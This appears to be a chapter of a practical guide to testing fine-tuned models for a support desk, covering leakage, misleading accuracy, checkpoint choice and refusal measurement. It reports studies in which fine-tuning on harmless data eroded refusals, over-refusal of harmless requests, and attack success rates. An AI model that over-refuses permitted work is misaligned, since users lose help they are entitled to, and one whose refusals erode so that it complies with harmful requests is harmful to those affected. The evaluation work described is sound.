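The desk should first test the original model with a good prompt that contains the guideline, the permitted labels and a few examples. It should put as much work into this prompt as it would if training were impossible. If the original model sorts 91% of messages correctly with this prompt and the fine-tuned model sorts 93%, training gained 2 points, even if the original model did much worse with a careless prompt.

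Everything else about the comparison should stay the same. Abouzahra (*Learning When to Withdraw*, 2026) trained four versions of a small Qwen model to manage prepared tasks such as purchase orders. When a supplier loses its certification, for example, the model has to withdraw the orders that depended on it and leave the others alone. In the main comparison, untrained models with the full policy in their prompt made at most 6% of the necessary withdrawals, while the trained ones made 46% to 86%. But the untrained models' weights were compressed to about 4 bits each and the trained models' to about 8, so compression may account for some of the gap.

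### Splitting the data without leakage

Leakage means information from the test messages has reached the training set. Suppose the shop holds out, for testing, a random tenth of the 5,000 examples that a teacher model wrote from 50 seed requests. The training set then contains about 89 rewordings of the situation in each test message, so the model can answer from memory.

The desk should therefore keep related examples on the same side of the split, including all messages from one customer, all examples from one seed or template, and both halves of a contrast pair. It's easiest to assign customers and seeds to training or testing before the teacher writes anything. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) split their facts about medicines by drug because their 1,848 doses included only 449 different values.

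A random split can also hide a misleading cue. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular dataset of genuine news articles from a single agency and fake ones from other outlets. After a random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in training. Removing the duplicates and two other giveaways only lowered a simple classifier's F1 from 0.994 to 0.981. The two groups of publishers also write in different styles, and a random split puts both styles in the training and test sets, so a classifier that relies on style can still score well. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, gives the same reason why a single 80/20 split can't detect a shortcut.

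DistilBERT, a small encoder, scored 0.999 on the random split. When the articles were split by topic, it scored 0.689 on topics absent from training, after a correction for the different share of fake articles. Its score of 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics did not predict this drop. Splitting by date made almost no difference, so it matters which group is held out. The shop could hold out a whole product range, or all the messages that one clerk answered.

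### Why a low loss is not enough

If all the disputes in the training data are angry, a model can reach the same loss with a wrong rule as with the right one. Measuring the loss on held-out messages won't distinguish the two rules if the disputes there are all angry too.

Averaging loss over tokens can also hide a change in the one decision that matters. If a model assigns the postcode check a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.7, its loss on that token rises by 1.25, but the average over a 200-token response rises by only 0.006.

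In Abouzahra's results, the model with the lowest training loss wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 test tasks whose backup, such as a second certified supplier, was still valid. The other three models each withdrew none or one. The first model's final loss was about 0.000015, compared with 0.0008 for the others. It trained on an original dataset, while the others trained on an enriched version that included tasks with a backup. It may have learned to withdraw any task that an event mentioned. The two datasets differed in other ways too, and the losses come from different examples, but a loss near zero didn't prevent the error.

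The tests revealed the error because they included cases where the model should leave a task alone as well as cases where it should withdraw one. The shop can do the same by holding out contrast pairs for each rule and counting a pair as passed only if both responses are right. A model that escalates everything gets half the messages right but passes no pairs.

Next, the desk should test unfamiliar wording. Somebody who wrote none of the demonstrations can reword 100 held-out messages and the system message so that the correct responses stay the same. Heimann and Jacob tested for this in one of their datasets by presenting each fact under four different headings in training and a fifth in testing. If accuracy falls sharply on the reworded messages, the model probably relies on particular phrases.

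The last test covers behaviours that the desk didn't try to change, such as following unrelated instructions. Neither of Abouzahra's datasets contained tasks that were allowed separately but forbidden in combination. All four trained models handled such combinations worse than two larger untrained models did, even though the prompt still stated the rule.

Validation loss, the loss on held-out examples, is still useful for choosing settings. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared runs with different learning rates and batch sizes on four customer datasets. With the model, dataset and training method fixed, runs with lower validation loss tended to get higher quality scores from the judges (rank correlations of −0.38 to −0.88). The relationship did not hold between model families. On some tasks, untrained Llama models had a lower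 loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse scores. The researchers work for Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. Their training data had already passed the same judges, so the relationship may be weaker on messier data.

### What 97% accuracy can hide

Suppose the held-out set contains 1,000 support messages, of which 40 need a member of staff.

| | Model escalates | Model answers | Total |
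|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs a person** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Doesn't need a person** | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| **Total** | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 20 + 950 = 970 of the 1,000 messages, or 97%, but a model that never escalated anything would score 96%. It misses half of the messages that should be escalated, so its recall is 50%. Of the 30 messages it does escalate, 20 needed it, so its precision is 67%.

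Cost is a better basis for comparing models than accuracy. If a review costs \$5 and a wrong action costs \$40, as before, and reviewers are always right, a more cautious model turns out to be cheaper despite its lower accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed escalations | Needless escalations | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | 96.0% | 40 | 0 | \$1,600 |
| The model above | 97.0% | 20 | 10 | \$950 |
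| A more cautious model | 93.6% | 4 | 60 | \$640 |

In longer tasks, one of Abouzahra's models agreed with the policy on 83% to 92% of individual decisions, depending on the test set, but still proposed at least one forbidden action in 30% to 53% of the scenarios.

For sorting, the desk should measure precision and recall for each label, because a model can mislabel all 20 late-refund messages in a set of 1,000 and lose only 2 points of accuracy. For extraction, it should count blank fields separately. Suppose 600 messages state an amount and 400 don't. If the model gets 570 of the amounts and 320 of the blanks right, its accuracy is 89%, even though it invents an amount for one in five of the messages that don't state one.

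To test refusals, the desk needs to measure both harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless emotional requests, tested a remedy that reduced wrong refusals in two models, but harmful compliance in one of them rose from 0.52% to 2.08%. The study also counted replies that acknowledge the user's feelings but neither refuse nor help. A refusal rate doesn't include these replies, so someone should also check whether harmless requests get a useful answer.

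### Refusals lost after arithmetic training

A model can stop refusing some requests after fine-tuning even if nothing in its training data concerns harm. Heimann and Jacob used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already refused most harmful requests, on one pass through 2,000 school arithmetic problems with worked solutions. They did this with five seeds, the numbers that determine a training program's random choices, and drew a new sample of problems each time. The refusal test had 420 harmful and 350 benign prompts, most of them from XSTest and similar benchmarks.

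| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Benign prompts refused | 19.8% | 7.3% |
| Arithmetic problems solved | 58.2% | 68.4% |

The model failed to refuse about 80 harmful prompts, up from about 19. Wrong refusals of benign prompts fell from about 69 to 26, so a team that measured only over-refusal would have seen an improvement. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts narrowed slightly, from 75.7 to 73.7 points. The model had mostly become more willing to answer any prompt, and slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from benign ones.

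The final answers made up 5% of the response tokens. When Heimann and Jacob gave these answers as much total weight in the loss as the worked solutions, the model refused 85.7% of harmful prompts and solved 67.4% of the problems. This kept about a third of the refusals that the model would otherwise have lost.

Results from one model don't carry over to another. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after the arithmetic training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca with the same settings. The shop therefore has to run a refusal test on its own model before and after training, even if its dataset only teaches the model to sort messages.

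Removing some training examples may make a model more resistant to attacks. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used a technique similar to LESS to search Tülu 3's training data for examples that push a model's weights in the same direction as unsafe responses do, then removed the closest 20%. One type of automated attack succeeded 37% of the time against a small Qwen model trained on the rest, compared with 47.7% after training on everything, and over-refusal usually stayed about the same. Removing the 20% that a language model rated least safe only lowered the attack success rate to 47.3%, probably because the damaging examples look harmless. A shop with 1,000 demonstrations can more easily add some refusals, along with answers to similar harmless requests, and test again.

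### Counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is to search responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Heimann and Jacob used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge instead, because they found that keyword matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models. Training changes a model's style, so the model may refuse with phrases the search doesn't include.

Counting refusals with a list of phrases can show a drop after training even when the model refuses just as often. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests both before and after training. If the phrase list catches 95% of the refusals before training and 70% afterwards, the measured rate falls from 85.5% to 63%.

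Two studies compared keyword matching with human labels for detecting refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), keyword matching missed 41 of 94 refusals in a sample from 32 models, mostly those with indirect wording. It classified 77.5% of all responses correctly, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), keyword matching agreed with human labels on 90% of responses to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals.

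Keyword matching can also overcount refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 63.1% with keyword matching and 58.6% with a model judge on the same responses. In most of the disagreements, the response opened with a warning and then complied.

Most lists of refusal phrases would miss the shop's refusals, which open with a reason instead of an apology. For the address rule, a program can search each response for the customer's address. A classifier of harmful content would be a poor way to detect wrong refusals, because wrong refusals and proper answers are both harmless. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates for fine-tuned models than keyword matching did.

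A model judge needs written rules for unclear cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it consists entirely of caveats, or if it responds to a harmful request without giving any usable detail. It puts clarifying questions about incomplete but harmless requests in a separate "ambiguous" category. Partial refusals are hard even for people to label. The two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 97% of plain refusals and 49% of partial ones.

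Judge models sometimes give no verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one model declined to judge a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none. The desk should count missing verdicts separately, because they are probably more common for sensitive requests. Clerks should also label about 200 responses themselves, half from before training and half from after, and calculate kappa between their labels and the judge's for each half.

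### Comparing checkpoints and seeds

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared the checkpoints within each of 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points higher than the worst.

It was much harder to pick a better checkpoint in advance. In 60 runs, Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples, then tested it on other problems. The chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by an average of 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). In the 75 runs, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave results 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one. O'Neill and colleagues got better results from validation loss, but they used it to compare separate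 runs with different settings.

The checkpoint that scores best in a test can owe part of its score to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 90% and the desk tests each on a different set of 200 messages. The best of the ten will score about 93% on average. Testing them all on the same messages reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The desk should therefore choose a checkpoint using one set of messages and report its score on another.

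Keeping the last checkpoint is a sensible default for a short run. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two passes through the data, validation loss rose, judged quality didn't improve and the models became worse at following general instructions. An earlier checkpoint may also be safer because broad misalignment can appear late in training.

To compare two datasets, the desk should train on each with at least three seeds. If one dataset gives 91%, 92% and 93% and the other 92%, 93% and 94%, the averages differ by one point, which is less than the two-point spread within each. For a serious failure, such as paying a refund before the postcode check, the desk should also look at the worst run, since it could have deployed any of these models.

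When two models answer the same messages, only the messages that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better. Suppose a new model corrects 14 of the old model's mistakes on 400 messages and makes 6 new ones. Its accuracy is 2 percentage points higher, but two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time.

### How much a small test can show

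If the model passes 100 refund tests without skipping the postcode check once, it could still skip the check in about 3% of refunds. For a true failure rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 tests, the limit $p$ is 3%, which would mean 60 unchecked refunds in a month with 2,000. To lower the limit to 0.5%, the desk would need 600 tests without a failure. The tests need to cover different situations, because 100 rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 100.

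The size of the whole test set matters less than the number of cases of each behaviour. In the table of 1,000 messages, the 97% accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 96% to 98%. The escalation recall of 50% is based on only 40 messages, so its interval runs from about 35% to 65%. The desk can narrow that interval by collecting more escalations directly, as it can for training examples.

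### From symptom to repair

The table shows where to look first when a test fails. Several faults can produce the same symptom, so somebody should read the failed messages alongside the most similar demonstrations before rewriting anything.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over the prompted model | The prompt was already enough, or the context lacks the necessary facts | Keep the prompt, or add the facts to the context |
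| Low loss, but one half of the contrast pairs fails | The demonstrations also fit another rule | Add pairs on which the two rules give different responses |
| High score on a random split, low score on new customers or wording | Related examples in training and testing, or too few wordings | Split by customer and template, and vary the wording |
| Too many messages get a rare label | The label is more common in training than in real traffic | Adjust the probabilities to the real frequencies |
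| Invented values in blank fields | The field is nearly always filled in training | Add messages that leave it blank |
| Most missed escalations concern one subject | Too few examples of it, or a clerk who labelled them all wrongly | Check every label on that subject, then collect more |
| Needless escalations or questions | No examples that only seem to need help | Add such messages with direct answers |
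| Harmless requests refused on one subject | Nearly all demonstrations on that subject are refusals | Add answers to similar harmless requests |
| Right outcome, but a skipped check | Archived cases with steps in the wrong order | Cut each case before the error and write the correct step |
| More harmful compliance after unrelated training | No refusals in the dataset | Add refusals and similar harmless requests, then measure both rates again |
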